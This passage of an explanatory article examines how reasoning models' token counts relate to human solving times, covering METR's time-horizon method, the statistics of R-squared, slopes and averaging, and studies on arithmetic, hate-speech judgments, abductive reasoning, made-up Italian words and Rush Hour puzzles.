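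Taking logarithms turns this into nearly the same equation as in item response theory. An important difference is that METR uses the logarithm of human time as a task's difficulty, rather than estimating difficulty from which models solve the task, so the result is in minutes and hours.

That works only if tasks that take people longer really are harder for models. Kwa and colleagues found that they are over METR's whole set of tasks, with an R-squared of about 0.8 between the models' average success rate and the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult 228 tasks were for 26 models and plotted difficulty against human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. A 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for models than a three-minute one, but a five-hour task was much more difficult than a 30-minute one, even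 though human time differs by a factor of ten in both pairs.

METR's March analysis calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for models, and it can be a poorer guide outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR follow-up in which human time had little relation to models' success on questions about videos. METR's January 2026 post reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive images poorly.

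The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. When METR compared such estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. In its January 2026 update of the test, METR reported measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the newest version in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

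Noise in the time estimates and the omission of failed attempts bias the results in opposite directions. A task may be among the longest on the list partly because its estimate was too high, so noise tends to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. METR calculated that correcting for this might lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in its March 2026 analysis, by 25% to 40%, though it considered the figure very uncertain. Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the failed attempts included and got horizons 28% to 47% longer.

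METR leaves out the human failures because many baseliners lacked the expertise, got bored or had something else to do, none of which would stop a model. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the baseliners themselves, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. They considered this artificially low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead counts the human failures and measures the task length up to which a model succeeds more often than people do. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. If the failures are largely a result of how METR paid people, the faster figure exaggerates the models' progress.

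METR's main conclusion, that horizons are growing exponentially, holds despite most of these problems. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even a threefold error would not turn a short task into a long one.

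Studies of reasoning tokens don't always have such a wide range. If the problems in a test take people between 10 and 40 seconds, threefold errors in the human times could put them in almost any order. Predicting tokens is also different from predicting success. METR's curve is based on whether a model solved each task, not how long it took, so even a model that wrote the same number of tokens on every task could fit the curve perfectly. METR notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go that a person would write and correct in stages.

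## What R-squared and the slope can show

A researcher can plot each problem as a point, using the model's token count and the time people took. Most studies summarize this plot in one or two numbers, usually a correlation, its square (R-squared), or the slope of a fitted line. These numbers leave out much of the plot's detail, so two models that behave quite differently can get nearly the same ones.

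### Correlation, R-squared and slope

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. If x is the human time on a problem, y is the model's token count, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all the problems, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where Σ means adding up over the problems. A problem raises r if its time and its token count are both above average or both below. The bottom of the fraction keeps r between −1 and 1. It also makes r independent of scale, so r stays the same if a model writes three times as much on every problem, or 1,000 tokens more on every problem.

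R-squared starts from the straight line that predicts the token counts with the smallest squared errors. If ŷ is the line's prediction for a problem, then

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A line that predicts no better than the average token count has an R-squared of 0, and a line through every point has an R-squared of 1. With a single predictor, R-squared is the square of the correlation r. Squaring removes the sign, so a model that wrote less on the problems that take people longer could still have a high R-squared.

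R-squared also depends on how widely the human times vary across the test problems. Suppose human time accounts for half the variance in a model's token use, so R-squared is 0.5. If researchers add easier and harder problems until the human times are spread twice as widely, the variance explained by human time quadruples. If the scatter around the line stays the same, R-squared rises to 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, although the model hasn't changed. METR's R-squared of about 0.8 between success and human time is probably high partly because its task lengths span a factor of 10,000. Comparing R-squared values between models makes most sense when the models worked on the same problems.

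Many studies, including *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, calculate r from the logarithms of token counts and human times. This r measures how closely the points follow a power law, and an error of 100 tokens on a short trace can count as much as an error of 10,000 on a long one.

The order of averaging and taking logarithms can matter too. *Pseudowords as probes* averaged each item's token counts before taking the logarithm, but took the logarithms of the human times before averaging them. In the earlier example of a phone call that interrupted one of five people, averaging first would put the item at 165 seconds, and taking logarithms first would put it at 54.

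The slope of the line through the logarithms is the exponent b in the power law:

b = r × (standard deviation of log tokens / standard deviation of log time)

The slope b can be 1 even when the points scatter very widely around the line, and noise in the human times makes the fitted slope too shallow. Using a single b also assumes that the same power law holds for easy and hard problems. Holmes and Schmitt plotted 3,839 attempts at 50 Project Euler problems and concluded that no single power law fitted them all.

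### Two models with nearly the same slope

Suppose that a puzzle comes in five levels of difficulty, and that two invented models, A and B, solve it with the following numbers of tokens. (They are unrelated to the models in the earlier table.)

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | 4 s | 7 s | 11 s | 15 s | 19 s |
| Model A | 2,000 | 2,600 | 3,400 | 4,200 | 5,000 |
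| Model B | 2,000 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Model A's token counts are exactly 1,200 + 200 × human time in seconds, so its R-squared is 1. But from Level 1 to Level 5, human time grows 4.75-fold and the model's tokens grow only 2.5-fold, so its tokens per second of human time fall from 500 to 263. The fixed 1,200 tokens cause this difference, and they don't affect R-squared.

From Level 1 to Level 2, human time and Model B's token use both grow 1.75-fold. After Level 3, its token use stops rising, while people need another eight seconds. Its R-squared is still about 0.75 because the first two levels are well below the others in both time and tokens, so a rising line fits fairly well.

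| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| R-squared of the logarithms | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Slope (tokens per second) | 200 | 193 |
| Log-log slope, b | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Taking logarithms makes Model B look better. The flat stretch from Level 3 to Level 5 runs from 11 to 19 seconds, which is slightly longer than the rising stretch before it, from 4 to 11 seconds. On a logarithmic scale, the flat stretch is much shorter than the rising one, because 19 is only 1.7 times 11, while 11 is 2.75 times 4.

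The log-log slopes are almost identical, but the exponent between neighbouring levels rises from 0.47 to 0.74 for Model A and falls from 1 to 0 for Model B. The fitted b lies between these values and forecasts Model B's token use poorly. For a level that takes people 40 seconds, the fitted power law predicts about 9,100 tokens, but Model B would use 5,000 if its plateau continued.

Zeller and colleagues found such a plateau in a real model, Gemini 3, whose token use didn't increase from Level 3 to Level 5 of a visual puzzle, while people kept taking longer. A plot of the points makes a plateau obvious, and so do the errors of the fitted line. For Model B, the line predicts too many tokens at the first and last levels and too few at the three in between. Noise alone wouldn't usually produce this pattern, but five points are too few to rule it out with much confidence.

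The numbers in the table don't depend on accuracy, so they can't show whether the extra tokens help. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning traces on six tasks from the MIT study by de Varda and colleagues, and in one condition removed the traces entirely. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six tasks. Token counts could still be a good sign of how hard a problem is for people, even if the model could have answered without most of the tokens.

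### Partial correlation

The study of abductive reasoning used a partial correlation to correct for the length of the problems. A formula gives the same result as the method of subtracting predictions. If p is the correlation between tokens and length, and q is the correlation between human time and length, then

partial r = (r − p × q) / √((1 − p²) × (1 − q²))

In that study, q was 0.669. If p were 0.5 and the ordinary correlation between tokens and time were 0.6, the partial correlation would be 0.41, and R-squared would fall from 0.36 to 0.17. If the ordinary correlation were 0.33 with the same p, the partial correlation would be zero, and length alone could account for the relationship.

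The result can depend on how researchers measure the quantity they control for. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* controlled for length in tokens, then repeated the analysis with length in words. The only significant difference was for GPT-OSS-120B, whose partial correlation was 0.08 higher with tokens than with words. *Pseudowords as probes* controlled instead for how easy the test items were to tell apart.

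A partial correlation removes only the straight-line effect of the quantities the researchers measured. If unfamiliar words slow people down and also make models write more, controlling for problem length won't remove that effect unless problems with unfamiliar words also tend to be longer.

### What averaging does to R-squared

Averaging can turn a weak correlation into a very strong one. Suppose difficulty level explains 30% of the variance between items in human time and 30% of the variance in tokens, with both rising in step from level to level. The other 70% of each is independent noise. Over single items, the correlation is √0.3 × √0.3 = 0.3, so R-squared is 0.09.

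Now suppose that the researchers average 30 items at each level. The differences between levels keep their variance of 0.3, but the noise shrinks from 0.7 to 0.7/30, or about 0.023. The expected correlation between the averages is about

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/30) ≈ 0.93

and R-squared is near 0.86. The figure from any one experiment would vary around that value, especially with few levels.

The two R-squared values come from the same data, and both are correct. The 0.86 means that the model reliably writes more at the levels that take people longer, while the 0.09 means that human time is almost useless for predicting the model's tokens on a particular item. Compared with guessing the average token count every time, using the human times would make the typical error only about 5% smaller.

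Averaging over items removes real differences between them as well as noise, whereas averaging over more people or more runs of the model mostly removes noise. Suppose one Level 3 puzzle takes people twice as long as another because it has a misleading first move, but the model uses fewer tokens on it. The model's token use doesn't match human time on these two puzzles, but the Level 3 averages would hide the mismatch. In the example above, the 70% might be mostly such differences rather than noise, and the R-squared of the averages would be just as high.

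The same problem arises when each point is the average of a whole type of task. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* therefore looks at the relationship within tasks and the relationship between tasks. Pooling items from several tasks into one correlation mixes the two. If people take much longer and models use many more tokens on logic puzzles than on simple sums, the pooled correlation can be high even if time and tokens are unrelated within each type of task.

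### Few points

Even if each average rests on 30 items, five averages are still only five points. The usual way to express the uncertainty is an interval devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher. It first converts r into a quantity z whose error is easier to calculate:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval for z, and reversing the formula turns the interval's ends back into correlations.

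For Model B, r is 0.86 and z is 1.31. With five points, the standard error of z is 1/√2, or 0.71, so the interval for z runs from −0.08 to 2.70. The interval for r runs from −0.08 to 0.99, which includes both no correlation and an almost perfect one. If the same r came from 50 items, the number in *Pseudowords as probes*, the interval would be 0.77 to 0.92.

Correlations between tasks have this problem too, because few studies include many tasks. According to Vankov and colleagues, the MIT study compared people and models on seven. With seven points, the 95% confidence interval excludes zero only if r is above about 0.75, and even an r of 0.95 has an interval from 0.69 to 0.99. Small differences between models' correlations are hard to interpret with so few points.

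Fisher's interval is only approximate here. It assumes that the points are independent draws from a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but researchers choose difficulty levels deliberately and space them out. It also counts every departure from the line as chance, so it can't be used to tell whether Model B's plateau is real or just random variation.

### Noisy measurements

Noise in the measurements limits how high r can be, however many points there are. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between problems. The correlation that researchers should expect to observe is

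observed r = true r × √(reliability of times × reliability of token counts)

The true r can't exceed 1, so the highest R-squared to expect is the product of the two reliabilities. In the earlier example of noisy puzzle times, the reliability was 0.29 with one person per puzzle, 0.62 with four, and 0.96 with 60. If the token counts have a reliability of 0.9, the ceiling on R-squared is 0.26 with one person, 0.56 with four, and 0.86 with 60. An R-squared of 0.5 would therefore be close to the ceiling with four people per puzzle, but well below it with 60.

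Researchers can estimate the reliability of human times by splitting the participants into two random halves and correlating the halves' average times on each problem. The reliability for the full group is somewhat higher than this correlation because the group is larger. Researchers can do the same for token counts by splitting repeated runs.

Some researchers divide the observed r by the ceiling to estimate the true r. The estimate is unstable when the reliabilities are low, and can exceed 1. The estimate also treats any error that everyone shares, such as the time needed to read a long text, as a real difference between problems.

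### Conditional R-squared

In some studies, "R-squared" means something else. Researchers who analyse individual responses rather than averages often use a mixed model, a regression that adjusts separately for each member of a group, such as each participant. For instance, one participant may be two seconds slower than average on everything. These separate adjustments are called random effects, and the predictors that apply to everybody, such as a problem's difficulty, are called fixed effects.

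A mixed model has two common versions of R-squared, for which *Using observation-level random effects to model overdispersion in count data* gives the formulas. If F is the variance that the fixed effects explain, G is the variance of the random effects, and E is the variance left over, then

marginal R² = F / (F + G + E)

conditional R² = (F + G) / (F + G + E)

The conditional R-squared also includes variance explained by some participants being slower than others. If a predictor had no effect but differences between participants accounted for 70% of the variance, the marginal R-squared would be 0 and the conditional R-squared would be 0.7.

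Marginal and conditional R-squared often differ widely. *Decomposition of Explained Variation in the Linear Mixed Model* (2022) attributes about 28% of the variance in a set of reaction times to a fixed effect of time and 51% to random effects, which gives a marginal R-squared of 0.28 and a conditional one of 0.79. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study in which 532 people judged how widely scientific claims apply, the figures for one model were 0.080 and 0.326. The study attributes the gap mainly to differences between participants.

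Statisticians don't fully agree on how to calculate R-squared for mixed models. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* calls the matter "particularly contentious", partly because such a model has unexplained variance at more than one level.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports a conditional R-squared of 0.87 between response times and the entropies of Centaur, the model trained to predict people's choices. The figure is 0.75 for entropies from Llama, the language model Centaur is based on, and 0.77 for those from conventional cognitive models. The article doesn't report a marginal R-squared for any of them. All three fits use the same response times, so differences between groups in the data may account for a large part of each figure. The article's statistical comparison strongly favours Centaur over both alternatives,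 but it doesn't measure how much of the variation Centaur's entropies explain by themselves.

The scale seems to matter here too. The published article uses the logarithms of response times and entropies. An earlier version, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), doesn't mention logarithms, and its conditional R-squared values are only 0.58 for Centaur, 0.40 for Llama and 0.38 for the cognitive models. Other details may have changed too, but the logarithms probably explain much of the difference between these values and the higher ones in the published article.

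A high R-squared of either kind does not show how a model produces its results. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur's close fit to human choices is unsurprising because it was trained to match them. They add that systems with very different internal workings can match human behaviour equally well. The first argument is weaker for reasoning models trained without human timings, but the second applies to them fully.

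### What a study should report

A study comparing token counts with human solving times should state what each point in its analysis represents and how many points there are, since an R-squared over 150 puzzles and one over five level averages are hardly comparable. It should report r with its interval and say whether it took logarithms. To support a claim that tokens are proportional to time, it should also report the log-log slope with an interval, or the intercept of the straight line. Reliability estimates would show readers how high r could have been. If the study uses a mixed model, it should report both the marginal and conditional R-squared.

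A report of these figures should also include accuracy at each difficulty level and a plot of the points. For Model B, an adequate summary would be that mean tokens and mean human time had a correlation of 0.86 across five difficulty levels (95% interval −0.08 to 0.99), the log-log slope was 0.60, and token use did not rise after Level 3.

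## Tests on individual problems and across types of task

The best-known comparison of token counts with human times is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in *PNAS* in November 2025. De Varda and colleagues gave people and DeepSeek-R1 the same problems from seven tasks. R1 tended to write more on the problems that took people longer. It also wrote more on the tasks that took people longer overall, and this match was much closer. Later studies have made the same comparison with decisions about hate speech, everyday explanations and made-up words, and the match mostly disappears with the made-up words.

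### From sums to grid puzzles

Two of the seven tasks are arithmetic, with the sums written in digits or in words. Syllogisms are short arguments, such as "all A are B and all B are C, so all A are C". In another logic task, the solver judges whether several statements are consistent with each other. Relational problems involve combining comparisons. For example, if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. The intuitive problems are short stories that call for a judgement about causes. In the last task, ARC, the solver works out a transformation from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

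Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, reused every task except ARC. They list the size of each task and people's accuracy, along with R1's accuracy when they ran it again:

| Task | Problems | People | Human accuracy | R1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 84 | 60 | 96.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | the same 60 | 95.1% | 94.2% |
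| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 | 84.6% | 100% |
| Consistency of statements | 20 | 84 | 83.9% | 100% |
| Relational reasoning | 84 | 310 | 72.1% | 94.2% |
| Intuitive reasoning | 144 | 58 | 81.6% | 88.9% |

De Varda and colleagues timed people and averaged the times for each problem. Within a task, the correlation between these averages and R1's token counts ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.57. Across the seven tasks, the correlation between average time and average token count was 0.97. According to MIT News, arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while ARC puzzles took the most of both.

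The correlation of 0.57 corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.32, and the correlation of 0.97 to about 0.94. People take far longer on grid puzzles than on sums, which is enough to predict that R1 will write far more on the puzzles. The time people took on a particular syllogism is much less useful for predicting how many tokens R1 will use on it. With an R-squared of 0.32, human time reduces the typical error in predicting R1's tokens by only about 18%.

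Noise in the human times explains only part of the shortfall. De Varda and colleagues found that the split-half reliability of these times ranged from 0.60 to 0.93, depending on the task. Even in the task with the least reliable times, the R-squared could reach at least 0.60 if R1's token counts had no noise. Some of the remaining gap may come from noise in the token counts. The rest reflects problems that are hard for people but easy for R1, or the reverse.

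The correlation of 0.97 comes from only seven points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.80 to almost 1. Within tasks, precision varies with the number of problems. A correlation of 0.57 would have an interval from 0.45 to 0.67 over the 144 intuitive problems, but from 0.17 to 0.81 over the 20 consistency problems.

### The length of the prompt

Some of the correspondence within tasks may come from reading rather than reasoning. When de Varda and colleagues controlled for prompt length, the correlation within tasks fell from 0.57 to 0.43, and the variance explained fell from about 32% to about 18%. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* cites a correlation of 0.27 for relational reasoning. This is below the lowest uncorrected value, so it is presumably also corrected for prompt length.

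Correcting for prompt length can also remove real differences in difficulty, as happens with sums. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder sums in four ways: addition versus subtraction, no carry versus a carry, two numbers versus three, and one digit versus two. The two GPT-OSS models wrote more on the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. The 48 include three effort settings that hardly changed the length of these traces, so they amount to little more than 16 separate tests. Adding a third number had one of the most reliable effects on both people and models. It makes the prompt longer, but it also adds a step to the calculation.

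Evidence is mixed on whether models write more when numbers have more digits. Vankov and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote about as much on one-digit sums as on two-digit sums, although people took longer on the two-digit sums. Their comparison used only 12 sums.

Controlling for length within tasks also does not affect the correlation of 0.97 between tasks. A sum in digits is a few characters long, while a story is much longer. R1 accepts only text, so it must receive the ARC grids as long strings of symbols. Part of the 0.97 could therefore reflect how much people and models had to read. Seven data points are too few to separate the effects of reading and reasoning with any confidence.

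### The same tasks with other models

De Varda and colleagues found similar patterns in at least five other open-weight models, including both GPT-OSS models, GLM-4.5-Air and two Qwen models. Hu and Wang reran the GPT-OSS models on the six tasks other than ARC, which they left out because it may depend more on spatial ability than on reasoning in language. The correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.87 for the 20B model and from 0.27 to 0.91 for the 120B model. They averaged about 0.5, close to R1's 0.57.

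Hu and Wang found a correlation of about 0.89 across tasks, with a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.99 because there were only six points. Chance could easily explain the drop from 0.97, but the absence of ARC may also have contributed. ARC had the highest values for both people and models, and a point far from the others can raise a correlation.

For R1 itself, Hu and colleagues got a mean correlation within tasks of 0.64 on the same six tasks, compared with 0.57 on seven tasks in the original study. Leaving out the ARC puzzles can't explain the increase, because the correlation for ARC would have to have been about 0.15, and the lowest in the original study was 0.34. R1's token counts or the details of the analysis must have differed between the two studies. A difference of 0.07 between two models' averages therefore doesn't deserve much attention.

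### Decisions without a right answer

Sums and logic problems have answers that a program can check, like the problems that developers use to train reasoning models. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty When Reasoning About Content*, looked for the same correspondence in decisions that have no right answer. In the United States, 1,854 adults each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Davidson also gave the 27,810 decisions to six models: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which were in the 2025 version, and the open-weight models Gemma 4 26B, Kimi-VL 16B and Qwen 3.5 9B.

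Davidson controlled the difficulty of each pair in advance by choosing which slurs the posts contained. People can pick the post with a racist slur if only one has it, but if both contain the same slur, they have to look at something else, such as the topic, the replies or the author. People took about 31% longer on pairs with the same slur, or with no slur in either post, than on other pairs. On the same pairs, the models wrote between 51% (Gemini) and 306% (Qwen) more tokens. All the pairs were of similar length, so reading can't explain much of the difference.

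Three raters also read 200 summaries of Gemini's reasoning. When the slurs were the same, 95% of the summaries mentioned the posts' topics, compared with 78% when the slurs differed. The summaries also mentioned the number of likes and the replies more often when the slurs were the same. A summary may not describe what the model computed, but these are consistent with the model considering more information when it couldn't decide from the slurs alone.

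The models' token counts did not closely track people's response times on every combination. On pairs with a homophobic slur in one post and a racist slur in the other, Grok wrote more than ten times as many tokens as on pairs where one post was racist and the other had no slur, while people took only 26% longer.

How strong the correlation looks depends on what each point represents:

| Each point is | Points | Correlation for the six models | Highest possible given noise in human times |
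|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | about 27,000 | 0.15–0.19 | not estimated |
| An average by slurs, topics and authors' identities | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| An average by slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| An average by slurs | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

The correlations for single decisions are much lower than the MIT study's 0.57, but they aren't comparable with it because only one person judged each pair of posts. This makes the times noisier than the MIT times, which are averages over many people. Davidson estimated that even a perfect measure of the separate effects of the posts' features would correlate at only about 0.26 with the times for single decisions.

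Averaging removes this noise, but that alone doesn't produce the high correlations. When Davidson sorted the pairs into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed at 0.14 to 0.19. Random groups are all about equally hard, so averaging shrinks the real differences between them along with the noise. The correlations rise only when the groups differ in the features that make a decision hard. They remain high, at 0.72 to 0.88, without the groups in which both posts had the same slur.

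Davidson considers the group correlations comparable to the 0.34 to 0.89 that de Varda and colleagues found within tasks. That comparison is too generous, because each data point in the MIT study is a single problem, while each of the 28 groups here averages almost a thousand different pairs. The group correlations suggest that models write more on the kinds of decision that slow people down. To find out whether models also write more on the particular pairs that slow people down, researchers would have to time many people on each pair.

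### Choosing between explanations

In September 2026, Henry Arthur of the University of Trento tested abductive reasoning, the search for the best explanation of some facts. In one item, a man named Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to pretend that something was part of the act. The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance. The second is the better explanation.

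Arthur recruited 127 people and excluded seven for implausible times. The remaining 120 each answered 40 of the 160 items, so about 30 people answered each one. Arthur set no time limit but asked them to be as quick as they could while remaining accurate. The items ranged from 19 to 70 words, so Arthur controlled for length in every comparison of tokens with time. The two explanations in each item differed in length by at most one word, so people couldn't use length as a clue.

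All seven reasoning models still showed a correlation with human time. For three of them, Arthur also averaged the token counts over repeated runs at a higher temperature:

| Model | One run at temperature zero | Average of repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 | 0.55 (25 runs) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.38 (10 runs) |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 | – |
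| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 0.32 (25 runs) |

DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek used to make R1, reached 0.20 when Arthur prompted it to think step by step, and the difference from R1 was not statistically significant.

The human times were fairly reliable (0.86), so noise in them doesn't explain why most of these correlations are modest. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest correlation. Its R-squared was 0.30, about 35% of the maximum possible given the noise in the human times, so roughly two-thirds of the repeatable differences in human time, after the correction for length, were unrelated to how much the model wrote.

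The repeated runs suggest that noise in the token counts also lowers the correlations, and Arthur thinks this may have happened in the MIT study too. The improvement with repeated runs was statistically significant for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B but not for R1. The comparison changed the temperature as well as the number of runs, so averaging may not explain all of the improvement. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation fell to 0.22 at a temperature of 2, even with 25 runs.

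Arthur chose this task partly because an item's logical form doesn't reveal its difficulty. Some forms of syllogism are known to be harder than others, so a model could learn to write more for those forms. Items about Alec and his phone have no such form, but they may contain other clues to difficulty, such as unusual situations. The test therefore makes it less likely that the model has just learned to write more in response to such clues, but doesn't rule it out.

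People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on the items R1 answered correctly, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Some of the items R1 missed may be misleading or have a doubtful official answer, and these would puzzle any careful reader.

### Made-up words

An October 2026 study, *Pseudowords as probes*, found much less. It used response times from two Italian experiments, each with 50 items and 60 native speakers. In the first, people saw a real word such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism) and chose which of two invented words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, seemed closer in meaning. In the second, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. The invented words have no meanings, but their letters can suggest some. An English speaker might expect a made-up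 word beginning with "gl" to relate to light, as "glitter" and "glow" do.

The researchers gave the items to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini three times each, then repeated the test with a prompt that asked the model to answer as a native Italian speaker would. The four correlations between tokens and human time were −0.10, 0.21, 0.02 and −0.05 for R1, and 0.28, 0.23, 0.01 and 0.16 for o4-mini. Of o4-mini's correlations, only the 0.28 was statistically significant (p = .046). If there were no real effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

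In the second experiment, o4-mini wrote more on items that divided people more, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.29 for the two prompts, but its token counts showed no reliable relationship with how long people took. The researchers advised caution about all these correlations because each is based on only 50 items.

Their caution is reasonable, because an experiment with 50 items would detect a true correlation of 0.33, the value for R1 in Arthur's test, only about two-thirds of the time. These results make a strong correlation on made-up words unlikely for R1, but a weak one is still possible.

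### Why the correspondence might fail

The reason may be that judging made-up words doesn't take several steps of reasoning. A harder sum has more steps for both people and models to work through. People in the Italian experiments answered by intuition, so there may have been no steps for a model to match. But hate speech decisions don't require a chain of deductions either, and token use still corresponded strongly to the time people took across kinds of decision. It may be enough that a hard item gives people and models more to consider, as the pairs of posts with the same slur did.

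The studies also differ in reading length, since every item in the Italian experiments was three words long. This would help explain why the uncorrected MIT correlations are so much higher than those for the made-up words. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because a correspondence remained in Arthur's test after correcting for length, and in Davidson's, where length hardly varied.

The made-up words may also have been too similar in difficulty to produce a clear correlation. On the average Italian item, people's answers were about as divided as a 71–29 split, so most items were hard to agree on. Many of Davidson's pairs were designed to be easy. Yet all seven models still showed a correspondence on Arthur's items, which came from a set that its creators had filtered to keep the harder ones.

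The models may have had little basis for choosing. When Davidson's posts differed most in offensiveness, the models matched people's choices on 84% to 97% of the pairs. In the Italian experiment with two invented options, R1 and o4-mini matched only 48% to 56% of people's choices, not reliably better than chance. Across the four conditions, o4-mini also gave the same answer in all three runs on only 16% to 32% of items, compared with the 25% expected by chance. R1 was somewhat more consistent, at 32% to 52%.

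People did respond to something in the invented words. Their preferences on each item were highly consistent between two halves of the participants, with reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.90. A simple program that compares short sequences of letters matched their choices 66% of the time in the first experiment. Language models split words into tokens that often break up these sequences, so they may miss the clues that people use. A model that can't detect what makes an item easy for people wouldn't be expected to write less on it.

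This seems the most likely explanation, but the second Italian experiment fits it less well. There, o4-mini agreed with people slightly more often than chance, at about 58% with both prompts, but its token counts followed their times no better. The Italian tests also differ from the others in steps, length and range of difficulty, so it's unclear which difference matters most. A fairer test would use made-up words and many more than 50 items, ranging from ones on which people nearly all agree to ones that split them evenly.

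### Which models the results describe

Most of the evidence about individual problems comes from open-weight models, especially DeepSeek-R1 and the two GPT-OSS models. The correlation between R1's token count and human time ranged from 0.89 on one MIT task to about zero on the made-up words. On Arthur's 160 items, the correlations for the seven reasoning models ranged only from 0.23 to 0.55. The type of problem therefore seems to affect the correlation more than the choice of model does, at least among these models.

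Larger models didn't have higher correlations in Arthur's test. GPT-OSS-20B had a higher correlation than both R1 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi-K2 (a trillion). But these models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and they differ less in the number they use than in the total.

The result for R1 doesn't carry over even to models trained on its output. Hu and colleagues tested six smaller models trained to imitate R1's reasoning traces. The correlation between token count and human time averaged 0.34 for these models, compared with 0.64 for R1 and 0.53 for the same smaller models without that training.

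There is less evidence on closed models. Davidson tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, all from 2025, and the Italian study tested one closed model, o4-mini. None of these studies included a Claude model. The newest models in any of them are Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 26B, which came out in March and April 2026. Both are small, and the evidence about them comes only from the hate speech decisions. Some recent models, unlike R1-Zero, were also trained with a penalty for long traces, so the results for R1 may not generalize well to them.

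## High R-squared without high accuracy in a Rush Hour puzzle test

DeepSeek-R1 solved most of the problems in the MIT study, often more reliably than people did. The visual puzzles in *MentisOculi* (Zeller et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) are much harder for models, so they can test whether a model that follows human time closely can still fail. The paper reports near-perfect straight-line fits for two models that did poorly on the puzzles and a looser fit for Gemini 3, the most accurate model.

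### The puzzle and the people

*MentisOculi* has five kinds of puzzle, all meant to be easier to solve by picturing the steps than by putting them into words. In one, the solver works out where the holes will be when a folded and punched sheet of paper is opened. People attempted only one of the five kinds, Rush Hour.

Rush Hour shows a parking lot from above. Each car has a letter and an arrow that marks its forward direction. Cars can move only forward or backward, and a moving car keeps going until it touches another car, an obstacle or the edge. The aim is to get the red car, R, to the exit. In the toy version the cars stand on a grid, but here they sit at odd angles and positions, so the picture is hard to reduce to a short list of grid squares.

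A puzzle's level is the minimum number of moves needed to solve it, from one to five, and each level has 30 puzzles. At Level 1 only the red car has to move, so the solver just chooses between forward and backward. A Level 3 solution might be "B backward, C backward, R backward".

Five PhD students provided the human times, including two authors of the paper who knew the puzzle well. The students had up to 30 seconds for each puzzle and were told to answer as quickly as possible. They typed two letters per move (AFBB moves car A forward and car B backward) and then pressed Enter. Their accuracy fell with difficulty but stayed above 60% at Level 5, the only level at which the five differed noticeably. Five practised people are enough to show how well people can do at their best, which is what Zeller and colleagues wanted to know, but too few to give precise times for single puzzles.

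### Three fits and the accuracies behind them

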